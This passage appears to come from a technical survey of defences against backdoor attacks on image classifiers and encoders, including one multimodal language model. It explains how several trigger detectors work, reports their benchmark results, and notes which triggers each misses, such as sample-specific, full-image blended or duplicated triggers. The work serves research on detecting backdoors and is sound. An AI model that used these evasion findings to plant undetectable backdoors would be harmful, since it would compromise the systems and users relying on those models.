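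The same masks could also arise if each piece of the trigger is enough on its own to activate the backdoor, as in the earlier thought experiment with a blended cartoon. The mask would then be small even though the model can also respond to the rest of the trigger. One could test which explanation is right by removing the part that CD found and checking whether the remainder still activates the backdoor.

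Which explanation is right matters little for detection, because both predict small masks. It matters more to a defender who wants to remove the trigger from an image, because if every piece of the trigger works on its own, deleting the extracted pattern would leave the backdoor active.

### Clean images can have tiny patterns too

Whether clean images yield large patterns depends on the extraction method. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found much smaller patterns for CIFAR-10 classifiers without backdoors, including a version of ResNet-18.

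Their method also looks for pixels that are sufficient for a prediction. It repeatedly removes the pixel whose removal lowers the model's confidence the least, replacing it with the average value over all images. It keeps a minimal set that still gives the predicted class a probability of at least 99%. These sets averaged less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels, and looked like meaningless dots.

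Carter and colleagues also reduced every test image to its top 5% of pixels. ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of these reduced images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full images. Four people classified a sample of the reduced images correctly only 19.2% of the time, while guessing would give 10%. With a random 5% of the pixels, the model did no better than guessing.

Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels, and a new ResNet-18 reached 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced the same way, so the dots were not just a quirk of one trained model. They take this as proof that the benchmark contains real statistical shortcuts. But the selection might explain part of the result, because the original model's prediction determines which pixels remain, and their positions could reveal the class.

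How can a clean image need 50 scattered pixels under one method and most of a horse under another? There are several differences that could explain it:

- Carter and colleagues only require high confidence in one class, while CD tries to preserve all ten logits.
- They always replace pixels with the same value, while a CD mask has to work with a new random colour at every step.
- CD's smoothing term favours connected areas, so a pattern of isolated dots is costly.

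The choice of $\alpha$ also affects the masks. Clean masks cover the main object partly because the recommended value is one at which masks focus on it, so this coverage is not independent evidence that the model recognises horses the way people do.

The comparison between clean and backdoor images still holds because Huang and colleagues used the same settings for both, but these issues limit what a defender can conclude from one mask. A large mask on a horse doesn't prove that the model needs the whole horse, and a mask's norm is meaningful only when compared with the norms of other masks from the same model and settings.

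### Looking for bias in photographs of faces

Backdoor triggers make a prediction too easy, and ordinary datasets contain other clues that do the same. Huang and colleagues therefore tried CD on CelebA, a face dataset with 40 yes-or-no attributes, without adding a backdoor. They trained a shared ResNet-18 feature extractor with a separate classifier for each attribute. For each classifier, they selected the 0.5% of training images with the lowest mask norms and checked which other attributes were unusually common or rare among them.

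They measured this with a bias score. For a classifier that predicts attribute $i$, the score of another attribute $j$ is

$$s(j,i) = \frac{P_{ij} - P_j}{\max(P_j,\,1-P_j)},$$

where $P_j$ is the share of all training images that have attribute $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is its share among the selected images. Suppose 15% of all images show blond hair, but 90% of the images selected for the gender classifier do. The score is then (0.90 − 0.15) / 0.85, or about 0.88. If blond hair were exactly as common in the selection as in the full dataset, the score would be 0.

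Huang and colleagues treat scores close to +1 or −1 as signs of a strong link, but most attributes can reach only one of these extremes. If no selected image showed blond hair, the score in this example would be −0.15 / 0.85, or about −0.18. The score can't be strongly negative for a rare attribute or strongly positive for a common one, so ranking attributes by its absolute value will miss some links.

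For the gender classifier, the two most predictive attributes were blond hair and heavy makeup. Other researchers had already identified these as a bias in CelebA, and CD found them without anyone specifying them in advance. Across all the classifiers, several of the links with scores above 0.8 in absolute value resemble common stereotypes, such as the links between men and various kinds of beard, or between makeup and arched eyebrows.

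Brown and black hair had negative scores for gender. Huang and colleagues interpret this to mean that gender is hard to predict for people with these hair colours. A simpler explanation is that few people have two hair colours. If 90% of the selected images show blond hair, few can show brown or black hair, regardless of how the model uses those colours.

The score alone also can't show that the classifier uses an attribute. In a dataset where half of the people are women, half of the women wear heavy makeup and none of the men do, makeup appears in 25% of all images. If the selected images contained only women, chosen without regard to makeup, makeup would appear in 50% of them and get a score of 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. A moderate score can therefore arise just because the selected images are mostly of one gender, but a score near 1 is harder to explain this way.

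The masks help with this problem because they show which part of the face the classifier relies on. In Huang and colleagues' examples, the masks matched the areas where a person would look for each attribute. If the mask for a gender prediction covers only the hair, that is more direct evidence of a hair-colour shortcut than the score is.

### Why a small pattern doesn't prove an attack

CD finds shortcuts even in a dataset that nobody has attacked, so a small pattern doesn't prove that an image carries a trigger. Huang and colleagues recommend carefully examining images with low mask norms even in datasets without backdoors, because those images may be biased.

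Carter and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that did well on its test set but relied on rulers in the photographs, which were there when dermatologists already suspected cancer. CD might well reduce such a photograph to a piece of the ruler. A defender who automatically discarded images with small patterns would then lose genuine photographs of cancer.

No detector can avoid this problem completely. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that a defender can't distinguish backdoors from naturally occurring features without assuming something about the structure of the training data. Suppose half of the horse pictures in a dataset come from one photographer, who puts a small logo in the corner of every picture. An attacker planting a clean-label backdoor could produce exactly the same images and labels, so the data alone can't show whether there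 was an attack.

Each detector therefore needs an assumption, which researchers don't always state. Khaddaj and colleagues build their detector on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. CD depends on the assumption that a model needs less of a backdoor image than of a clean one to make its prediction. That assumption can fail for clean images that contain an easy shortcut.

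Whether a flagged clean image counts as a mistake depends on the defender's goal. In the logo example, nobody attacked the dataset, but anyone could paste the logo onto a picture of a ship and might get the label "horse". A defender who cares about this weakness would want to know about clean images that contain the logo, while one who only wants to remove poisoned data would count them as false positives.

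Results from Carter and colleagues suggest another possible source of false positives. Images their models misclassified had smaller sufficient patterns than correctly classified images, even though the models were less confident about the misclassified ones. If this also holds for CD, a defender would flag some clean images simply because the model misclassifies them. This problem would probably matter more at test time, since models usually make fewer mistakes on the images they trained on.

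### Each image on its own

CD analyses each image separately. According to *Code for ICLR 2023 Paper "Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image"*, the software takes a batch of images and returns one mask for each. It doesn't compare the masks or combine them into a shared trigger.

Repetition still matters indirectly, because it is how the model learned to rely on the trigger. But CD measures only the result of that learning in one image. Unlike some other methods, it does not test whether the same pattern occurs in other images.

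The mask norm also discards the location of the pattern. Suppose 100 images all have mask norms of 12. In 50 of them, the mask covers the same few pixels in the bottom right corner. In the other 50, it covers an eye, a wheel or a patch of sky. CD gives all 100 images the same score, although the first 50 look much more like a patch attack.

A defender can learn more from the results by comparing the masks of flagged images. If many highlight the same corner, the original pixels there are worth checking for a patch. This works less well for triggers that vary in position or form, and it wouldn't distinguish an attacker's patch from a photographer's logo, because both recur. To tell those apart, the defender would need to know where the images came from.

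## Other ways to locate a trigger in an image

CD needs the model's gradients, checks one image at a time, and returns a mask and a score. This doesn't suit every defender. A company that uses a classifier through an online service sees only its predictions. A team that has just downloaded a finished model may not have any suspicious images yet. And a driving system still has to recognize a stop sign that someone has put a sticker on, so it would be better to repair the image and classify it than to discard it.

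Methods exist for each of these situations, but they all rely on assumptions about the trigger, and those assumptions largely determine which attacks the methods miss.

### Searching the model for a trigger

A defender who has the whole model and some clean images can look for a trigger without having seen a backdoor image. The best-known method of this kind is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). It starts from the observation that a trigger is a small change that moves any image into the target class. Moving every image into some other class should take a much larger change.

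For each class $y_t$, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t,\, f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\|m\|_1$$

over a set of clean images $x$. The first term is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions for the altered images and $y_t$, and the second keeps the mask small. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the same mask and pattern convert more than 99% of the clean images.

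This gives one mask per class, and the next step is to check whether any of them is unusually small. Neural Cleanse takes the median of the mask norms, calculates how far each norm is from it, and takes the median of those distances, which is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class is its own distance divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. (For normally distributed data, the constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation.)

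Suppose a model has seven classes with mask norms of 20, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130. The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 20, 10, 0, 10, 20 and 30, so the MAD is 20. The class with the norm of 20 has an anomaly index of 80 / (1.4826 × 20), or about 2.7, and the other classes have indices of about 1 or less. Neural Cleanse flags classes with a small mask and an index above 2, so it would flag only this one.

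Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. In two cases, Neural Cleanse flagged the target label but also flagged labels that were not targets. There were 23 of these in a face recognition model with 1,283 people and one in a model with a Trojan attack.

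The recovered triggers worked, but they didn't always match the attacker's. In the four models with BadNets patches, they appeared in the right place, sometimes with pixels missing. For one face model, the recovered trigger's mask norm was 171, compared with 576 for the real trigger. In the two models with a Trojan attack, the recovered trigger looked different from the real one and was in a different part of the image. A defender who searched the training set for the recovered pattern could miss the real one.

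For the model that classifies 1,283 people, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping the search early for unpromising classes reduced the total to 1.3 hours.

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small, on most classes not being targets, and on one pattern working for every image. It should therefore work less well on triggers that cover the whole image, because the mask for the target class may not be an outlier, and on sample-specific triggers, because no single pattern works for every image.

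Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, point out another problem. When Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that turns a picture of Leonardo DiCaprio into "Hugh Jackman", it can reconstruct parts of Hugh Jackman's face instead of the trigger. Their method tries to keep the ordinary features of the target class out of the search:

1. Take a clean image and train a generative network to produce a pattern that supports the image's current label. Add the opposite of this pattern, which pushes the image away from its own class without pulling it towards any other.
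2. Record where the image ends up. If images from one class move to a particular other class unusually quickly and often, treat that pair of classes as suspicious. Sun and colleagues call this screening stage Steps.
3. For the suspicious pairs, train a second model on clean images. Alter an image in various places, and compare how strongly the suspect model and the clean model react to each change.
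4. Keep only the places where the difference falls between two thresholds, and repeat the search there to recover the trigger. This stage is called Differential-Middle-Slice (DMS).
5. Add the recovered trigger to clean images, keep their correct labels, and train the suspect model on them so that it unlearns the backdoor.

The quantity in steps 3 and 4 is

$$\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|_2 - \|f_s(x)-f_s(x_i)\|_2,$$

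where $x_i$ is the altered image, $f$ is the suspect model and $f_s$ is the clean one. The double bars with a 2 stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Sun and colleagues look in the middle of the range because they expect a model to respond most strongly to ordinary features, less to the trigger, and least to noise.

They tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), the German traffic signs and photographs of 83 celebrities (PubFig). The triggers included small squares, stripes across the whole image, a coloured square on top of the face and a smile. In six of the seven combinations of dataset and attack, the full method caught at least 98% of the backdoored classes. The exception was the stripes on traffic signs, where it caught 83%, while Neural Cleanse caught 10%. (These rates count classes, so they aren't comparable with rates for individual images.)

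After the repair, the ASR was between 0.04% and 2.60%. This doesn't by itself show that the triggers were recovered accurately because, as Sun and colleagues note, unlearning with random images in place of the trigger can also push the ASR below 30% if the defender knows the backdoored class. In a direct comparison of pixels, the recovered stripes were much less accurate than the recovered squares. On the traffic signs, the average pixel difference was 0.29 for stripes and 0.02 for squares.

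The processing times, in seconds per image, also need some care:

| Dataset | Classes | Neural Cleanse | Steps (screening) | DMS (locating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 2.32 | 0.14 | 2.51 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 74.84 | 0.27 | 22.12 |
| PubFig | 83 | 249.69 | 0.53 | 541.26 |

Screening is between 17 and 471 times as fast as Neural Cleanse because it doesn't go through the classes one by one. But locating the trigger in a celebrity photograph takes nine minutes, more than twice as long as Neural Cleanse takes. The method therefore saves time only if screening leaves few images in which to locate a trigger.

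Isolate Trigger relies on the model responding less to the trigger than to ordinary features. Sun and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers usually add a backdoor by briefly fine-tuning a model that has already been trained for a long time. The justification is weaker when an attacker poisons the training data, because the model is then trained on the trigger from the first epoch. If the model responds to the trigger as strongly as to the main object, the trigger will fall outside the middle slice and the method should miss it.

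The method also finds patterns in models without a planted backdoor, and those patterns worked between 74% and 90% of the time. A working pattern, like a small CD mask, doesn't prove that there was an attack.

### Pasting a region onto other images

SentiNet (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) starts from a single suspicious image, as CD does, but then uses other images to test what it finds. It was designed for attacks that are localised, meaning they occupy one small connected area, and universal, meaning the same object works on any image. Backdoor patches fit this description, and so do adversarial patches, which are stickers designed to fool a model that has no backdoor.

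SentiNet first uses Grad-CAM to look for the region behind the prediction. Grad-CAM uses gradients from a network's last layers to draw a coarse heat map of the areas that support a class, and SentiNet keeps the areas with at least 15% of the maximum heat. In a face recognition model, this region might contain both the trigger and the person's real face. To separate them, SentiNet runs the model on separate segments of the image to find other plausible classes, draws heat maps for the top two, and subtracts each from the original region. This should remove the real face and leave the trigger. SentiNet then tests the original region and the two reduced ones.

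Next, SentiNet pastes the region onto clean images and counts how many of them the classifier gives the same label as the suspicious image. Suppose a defender has 100 clean images, none of which show a horse. Pasting in a region with a trigger for "horse" might make the classifier label 95 of them "horse", while a region with a real horse's ear might do so for three.

CD can show that a pattern, whether the trigger or the ear, is enough for the prediction against a plain background. The pasting test shows whether the pattern also overrides the content of real photographs. If it does so in many unrelated photographs, the defender has shown that its effect recurs, while needing only one image that contained the trigger.

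Pasting a large region, such as a whole horse, will change the label just by covering the object in the other image. SentiNet controls for this by filling the same area with noise instead and measuring how confident the model remains. Noise should have little effect when it covers only the area of a small trigger, but noise as large as the horse should disrupt the model about as much as the horse did. SentiNet runs both tests on clean images, fits a boundary around the results, and flags any image that falls outside it. The defender doesn't need examples of attacks to set the boundary.

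Chou and colleagues report that SentiNet has an average true positive rate of 96.22% and a false positive rate of 4.64% across poisoned models, models with altered weights, and adversarial patches. SentiNet needs about six forward passes for every clean image in the test set when it uses three regions and two versions of each, or about 600 passes for 100 clean images.

The test fails for triggers that don't transfer between images, such as sample-specific triggers under the strict definition. Pasting such a trigger onto other images leaves their labels unchanged, so the defender would wrongly conclude that the pasted region is harmless. Huang and colleagues cite sample-specific attacks as able to evade both SentiNet and Neural Cleanse.

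Warps and filters cause a slightly different problem, because the attacker applies the same operation to every image but the defender cuts out a piece of one result. If that piece is a slightly bent horse's leg, pasting it onto a ship doesn't bend the ship. A blended cartoon is the same in every image but has no compact region to cut out, so the test works only if a fragment of the cartoon is enough to activate the backdoor. CD avoids these problems because it never moves a pattern to another image.

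Like CD, the pasting test can't tell an attacker's patch from a photographer's logo that the model has learned to rely on.

PatchSearch searches an entire training set for patches with this kind of effect. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) introduced it for self-supervised learning, in which a model learns features from unlabeled images. Without labels, a person can't look for wrong ones, and a pasting test must measure changes in the model's features instead of counting changed labels.

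PatchSearch ranks images by a poison score. Even when it scored every image in the dataset, the scores sometimes failed to separate the poisoned images precisely, so the method also needs a classifier to pick them out after the ranking. On a dataset with no poisoned images, PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images, or 5% of the set, which reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. The method assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the pictures, an assumption that doesn't hold for blends, filters, warps or large patches.

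### Covering an image step by step

Many teams build on an encoder, a feature extractor that another organisation has trained. They may have no access to its training data and no clean images that resemble that data. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for this case that needs only the suspicious image and the encoder's output, a list of numbers called an embedding. (This Huang is not the one who led the work on CD.)

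BackdoorIDS gradually covers up the image and watches how the embedding changes. In a backdoor image, the trigger should dominate the embedding, so covering other parts makes little difference. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the backdoor stops working and the embedding jumps. The embedding of a clean image should change more smoothly. The procedure is:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells.
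2. Cover the cells one after another in a random order, until three quarters of them are covered.
3. Run every version of the image through the encoder and store the embeddings.
4. Calculate the average distance between the first five embeddings.
5. Multiply this distance by a constant to get a radius. The constant is 5 for the smaller encoders and 50 for large pretrained ones.
6. Group the embeddings with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points with enough neighbours within the radius. Flag the image if there is more than one group.

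Suppose the first five embeddings of a backdoor image are 0.001 apart on average. With a constant of 5, the radius is 0.005. If the embedding later jumps by 0.3, DBSCAN will put the embeddings before and after the jump in different groups. In a clean image, the first five might be 0.02 apart, which gives a radius of 0.1. If the embedding keeps drifting by about 0.02 per step, each embedding is within the radius of the next, and DBSCAN will put them all in one group.

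Huang, Li and colleagues tested four attacks, and backdoored images made up 5% of each test set. CLIP is an encoder trained to match images with text, and LLaVA-1.5 is a language model that uses such an encoder to process images.

| Attack | Encoder or model | Test images | TPR | FPR | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | house numbers | 95.78% | 17.38% | 0.031 |
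| Drupe | ResNet-34 | traffic signs | 82.75% | 19.18% | 0.032 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 93.08% | 28.38% | 0.219 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with a vision transformer | ImageNet | 95.84% | 25.76% | 0.201 |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | photographs to caption | 97.00% | 23.78% | 3.225 |

The TPR for Drupe is low partly because the attack did not always work. Of the 109 backdoor images that BackdoorIDS missed, only about half activated the backdoor.

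The false alarms are a bigger problem. With the vision transformer, the test set had 2,500 backdoor images and 47,500 clean ones. At the rates in the table, BackdoorIDS would flag about 2,400 backdoor images and 12,200 clean ones, so more than four in five flagged images would be clean. If every flagged image counts as a failure, clean accuracy falls from 61.39% to 46.92%. Huang, Li and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for the added security, but whether it is would depend heavily on the application.

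Larger cells reduce false alarms. With an 8 by 8 grid, the false positive rate for the vision transformer fell to 6.67%, while the true positive rate fell to 86.4%. This grid seems like a better starting point than the default for a defender who can't accept losing a quarter of the clean images.

The method works only if the trigger still works after the first few cells are covered and stops working before three quarters of the image is covered. A trigger that fits into a single cell has a one in four chance of never being covered, and then there is no jump. The tests didn't include triggers this small. In BadEncoder and Drupe, for example, the trigger was a white square that took up about a tenth of the image. If the trigger is a picture blended over the whole image and any small piece of it can activate the backdoor, it may keep working until the end. BadVision was the only attack in the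 test with a blended trigger of this size. BackdoorIDS caught it almost every time, but the result comes from just 100 backdoor images.

BackdoorIDS doesn't show where the trigger is, so a defender who wants to see the trigger needs another method. It covers the cells in a random order, and the jump depends on all the cells covered so far, so the last cell covered before the jump is only a weak clue to the trigger's location.

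### Repairing the image

Purification means removing the trigger from an image so that the model can classify what remains. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes TRIM, which does this using only the classifier's predicted labels. It needs no gradients, embeddings or clean images, but it uses several other pretrained models.

1. Divide the image into regions with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model. Summarise each region as a list of numbers with a separate encoder.
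2. Set aside any region that covers more than 25% of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background.
3. Compare each remaining region with regions from earlier images. If it is similar enough to one of them, reuse the earlier verdict.
4. Otherwise, paint over the region and run the classifier again. If the predicted label changes, mark the region as suspicious.
5. Paint over all the suspicious regions in the original image, and use the classifier's prediction for the result.

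For small images, TRIM fills a region in from the surrounding pixels. For larger ones, it uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill the region with plausible content. The similarity in step 3 is $\exp(-\gamma\|z_i-z_j\|_2^2)$, where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the summaries of the two regions and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Identical regions have a similarity of 1, and TRIM reuses a verdict when the similarity is above 0.9.

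Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM lowered the average ASR from 97.94% to 3.77% and clean accuracy from 91.89% to 85.83%. On ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the average ASR fell from 78.45% to 5.06% and clean accuracy from 81.58% to 76.81%. One of the five ImageNet-10 attacks had an ASR of only 10.46% without any defence, so there was little for TRIM to reduce.

TRIM cut the ASR of the "Blended" attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 6.13%, probably because the trigger was small. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the triggers in these experiments as 3 by 3 pixels, so "Blended" seems to mean a small, faint patch instead of a Hello Kitty image over the entire picture. If so, the result is weak evidence of how TRIM handles full-image blends. TRIM should fail against those, because painting over one region leaves the rest of the trigger in place.

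Two triggers in the same image can also defeat the test in step 4. If each is enough to produce the target label, painting over either one leaves the label unchanged, and TRIM marks neither as suspicious. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this limitation, but in their test with two triggers, the ASR still fell from 91.56% to 3.45%, perhaps because one trigger was stronger than the other.

TRIM was least effective against Input-Aware, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. TRIM reduced the attack's success rate from 98.12% to 16.34%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that such triggers are harder to isolate and less likely to match a region from an earlier image.

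TRIM reuses its earlier results for regions that look alike, so after 1,000 images it had to paint over and test only 10% of the candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10. But a similar appearance is weaker evidence than SentiNet's pasting test, because two regions can look alike without having the same effect on the classifier. If TRIM wrongly marks a dog's ear as a trigger, it may erase similar ears from later pictures.

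A test of different similarity thresholds suggests that this risk is serious. On part of ImageNet-10, the undefended classifier was 79.1% accurate on clean images. TRIM lowered this to 73.1% at a threshold of 0.95, 62.0% at 0.90 and 24.9% at 0.80. For clean images, these figures don't support Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's description of the method as robust across a wide range of settings.

The published running times are hard to reconcile. A Stable Diffusion reconstruction takes 5.87 seconds, and an ImageNet-10 image has around 50 regions, so testing them one at a time would take about five minutes, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also report a total of about 7 seconds per image for this work. Reused verdicts or parallel processing might explain some of the difference. A lighter version, which fills in regions from nearby pixels, takes 0.02 seconds per region.

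### Choosing a method

The published detection rates can't be used to rank these methods because they measure different things. The rates for Neural Cleanse and Isolate Trigger are for models or classes, while those for SentiNet and BackdoorIDS are for images. The main results for TRIM show how often an attack still works after the repair. A defender should first rule out the methods that need access or data the defender doesn't have, and then consider which triggers the remaining methods are likely to miss.

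| Method | Access | Clean data needed | Cost | Output | Unsuitable triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | gradients | a set of clean images | one search per class; 5.2 hours for 1,283 classes | suspicious classes and a trigger for each | large or sample-specific |
| SentiNet | gradients | a set of clean images | about 6 forward passes per clean image, for each image checked | suspicious region and a verdict on the image | spread over the image, or sample-specific |
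| PatchSearch | the training set and a model trained on it | none | a search through the training set; loses about 5% of a clean set | images to remove | anything other than a patch smaller than the object |
| Isolate Trigger | gradients and weights | enough to train a small clean model | under 1 second per image to screen, up to 9 minutes to locate | suspicious classes, a trigger and a repaired model | those the model responds to as strongly as to ordinary features |
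| BackdoorIDS | embeddings | none | 0.03 to 3.2 seconds per image | a verdict on the image, without a location | tiny, or able to work from any small piece |
| TRIM | predicted labels | none | about 7 seconds per large image, or less with lighter components | a repaired image and a new prediction | full-image, sample-specific, or several that each work alone |

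## Detection results by type of attack

Huang and colleagues tested CD and five other detectors on the same backdoored models and images, so the detectors can be ranked directly, which separately published detection rates don't allow. CD-L had by far the best average, but its results varied a lot between networks, and some test conditions put the other detectors at a disadvantage.

### Attacks, models and baselines

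The benchmark covers twelve attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%. Eleven are the CIFAR-10 attacks whose patterns Huang and colleagues examined. The twelfth is ISSBA, a sample-specific attack that uses an encoder to hide a text string in each image. They ran ISSBA only on the 200-class ImageNet subset, and repeated BadNets on that subset and on GTSRB, the traffic sign dataset, for a total of 14 combinations of attack and dataset.

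The benchmark has 64 backdoored models, 55 of them for CIFAR-10. For each attack on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, it includes five networks: ResNet-18, VGG-16, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV2 (a compact network for mobile devices) and PreActResNet-101 (a 101-layer relative of ResNet-18). For the ImageNet subset, it includes only ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-b0.

The five baselines score an image as follows:

- STRIP blends the image with many other images and records what the model predicts for each mixture. As Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, explain, predictions that hardly vary (low entropy) suggest that a trigger is overriding everything else in the picture.
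- Activation clustering (AC) takes the deep features of all images with the same label and splits them into two groups. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data, as a sign that one of them is poisoned.
- Spectral signatures (SS) finds the direction in which the deep features of images with the same label vary most. According to Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, images far from the average in that direction are suspicious.
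- Frequency analysis breaks the image down into coarse and fine wave patterns and passes them to a separate classifier that has learned to recognise triggers. The score is this classifier's estimated probability of a trigger, and the backdoored model plays no part in it.
- Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) looks at the training loss, which measures the mismatch between the model's prediction and the image's label. Images with a low average loss over the first 20 epochs are suspicious, because models tend to learn backdoors quickly.

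### Results by type of trigger

The table gives the average AUROC on the training sets, in per cent. The first five rows are for CIFAR-10, and they group attacks with similar triggers.

| Trigger | CD-L | CD-F | Frequency | ABL | STRIP | AC | SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or a few pixels (BadNets, Trojan, Dynamic) | 96.3 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 86.5 | 93.7 | 75.0 | 62.9 |
| Blended picture or signal (Blend, SIG) | 95.2 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 92.8 | 83.1 | 80.3 | 55.3 |
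| Calculated noise (CL, FC) | 99.0 | 94.0 | 98.8 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 77.0 | 52.2 |
| Change of style (DFST, Nashville, Smooth) | 92.7 | 86.6 | 69.8 | 81.6 | 56.1 | 83.9 | 69.0 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 95.7 | 86.6 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 71.6 |
| BadNets on GTSRB | 99.3 | 99.6 | – | 67.8 | 57.3 | 98.2 | 70.0 |
| BadNets on the ImageNet subset | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | 83.4 | 96.1 | 95.8 | 99.7 |
| ISSBA on the ImageNet subset | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | 97.0 | 70.4 | 100.0 | 42.2 |
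| Average of the 14 combinations | 96.5 | 92.7 | 84.6 (CIFAR-10 only) | 83.6 | 78.6 | 82.6 | 63.8 |

CD-L had an average AUROC of 96.45% on the training images and 94.90% on the test images. The best baseline, frequency analysis, averaged 84.62% and 82.51%. Huang and colleagues tested frequency analysis only on CIFAR-10, while CD-L's average includes its nearly perfect results on the other two datasets. On the CIFAR-10 training sets alone, CD-L averaged 95.5%, which reduces its lead over frequency analysis from 11.8 to 10.9 percentage points.

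A baseline beat CD-L on five of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks. STRIP was better on BadNets (97.89% against 94.03%), frequency analysis on CL and WaNet, and ABL on DFST and SIG. Except on BadNets, the differences were all below one percentage point. But each of these baselines did hardly better than guessing on at least one attack. STRIP fell to 51.62% on Nashville, frequency analysis to 51.32% on Smooth and ABL to 56.66% on WaNet. CD-L's lowest average for any attack was 88.96%. For a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect, this consistency matters more than a better score on a particular attack.

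CD-L had its lowest averages on two attacks that change the style of the image, DFST (88.96%) and Smooth (91.09%). It did much better on Nashville (98.10%), which also changes the style, so the type of trigger alone doesn't explain the weaker results. STRIP, which blends images, did badly on all three, and Huang and colleagues conclude that blending doesn't work well against stylised triggers. This makes sense because a filtered photograph mixed with an unfiltered one no longer has the look that activates the backdoor, whereas a bright patch remains visible. Frequency analysis failed on Smooth because that attack smooths out the unusual frequencies that the method relies on.

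In the ABL results for ResNet-18, the training loss separated backdoor images from clean ones with an AUROC of only 51.42% for WaNet and 54.02% for Nashville. This suggests that, on average over the first 20 epochs, the network didn't learn these backdoors much faster than the ordinary task. CD-L still reached AUROCs of 95.71% and 98.85% on the same two models, so a backdoor can have a small mask even if the model doesn't learn it unusually early.

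### Clean-label triggers at test time

CD-L's AUROC dropped most on the clean-label attack (CL), from 98.75% on training images to 85.31% on test images. On the same test images, STRIP reached 96.04% and frequency analysis reached 91.59%.

The CL images probably differed between training and testing. In training, a CL image carries a patch and calculated noise that makes its real content less useful to the model. At test time, an attacker needs only the patch. Frequency analysis scored exactly 91.59% on both the CL and BadNets test sets. Since it uses only the images, the simplest explanation is that both sets carried the same patch without any noise. The model could then use the intact content of the CL test images as well as the patch, so CD may have had to keep more of each image.

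The attack also often failed on GoogLeNet, where only 53.6% of the triggered test images got the target label. CD-L's AUROC for that model was 65.27%, and excluding GoogLeNet would raise the average for CL to 90.3%. When a trigger fails, the model has probably classified the image from its ordinary content, so a large mask is correct. The image still counts as backdoored in the AUROC calculation, but missing it does little harm at test time when the prediction is correct anyway.

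(STRIP reached 94.41% on GoogLeNet, perhaps because blending in a second picture weakens the content of the original and lets the patch take over.)

### Large differences between networks

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, CD-L had an AUROC of 100% on ResNet-18 but only 74.10% on PreActResNet-101. The attack worked on 100% of triggered test images on both networks, so a failed backdoor can't explain the difference. The PreActResNet-101 result lowered the average for this attack to 94.03%. The other four networks, including ResNet-18, averaged 99.0%.

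The next table shows CD-L's results for each network on the training sets of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks.

| Network | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC | Attack with the lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.1% | 95.71% | WaNet |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.6% | 81.15% | DFST |
| VGG-16 | 95.9% | 86.37% | Smooth |
| GoogLeNet | 95.8% | 73.66% | Blend |
| PreActResNet-101 | 90.3% | 74.10% | BadNets |

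CD-L's AUROC was below 90% on seven of the 64 models, and four of those seven were PreActResNet-101 models. But CD-L sometimes did well on this network, reaching 100% with BadNets on traffic signs and 97.89% on CIFAR-10 with Blend, the attack that caused the most trouble on GoogLeNet. The poor results seem to come from particular combinations of network, dataset and attack, which makes them hard to predict.

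Huang and colleagues don't explain the 74.10%. Their $\alpha$ may not have suited the scale of this network's logits, since they used the same value for every network trained on CIFAR-10. The result may also be specific to one trained model, since the benchmark gives a single figure for each combination and no margin of error. CD-L also did poorly on the test images for this model (77.63%), so the choice of images is unlikely to be the reason.

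The two baselines that rely on deep features varied even more. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, AC ranged from 45.05% on PreActResNet-101 to 99.97% on ResNet-18. SS had the worst overall average in the benchmark, yet it averaged 92.3% on ResNet-18 across the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks and did badly only against CL. On VGG-16 it averaged 34.8%, so it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than backdoor images. Tran and colleagues' own results were similar on VGG and ResNet, so the VGG-16 figures may reflect how this benchmark used the method more than the method itself.

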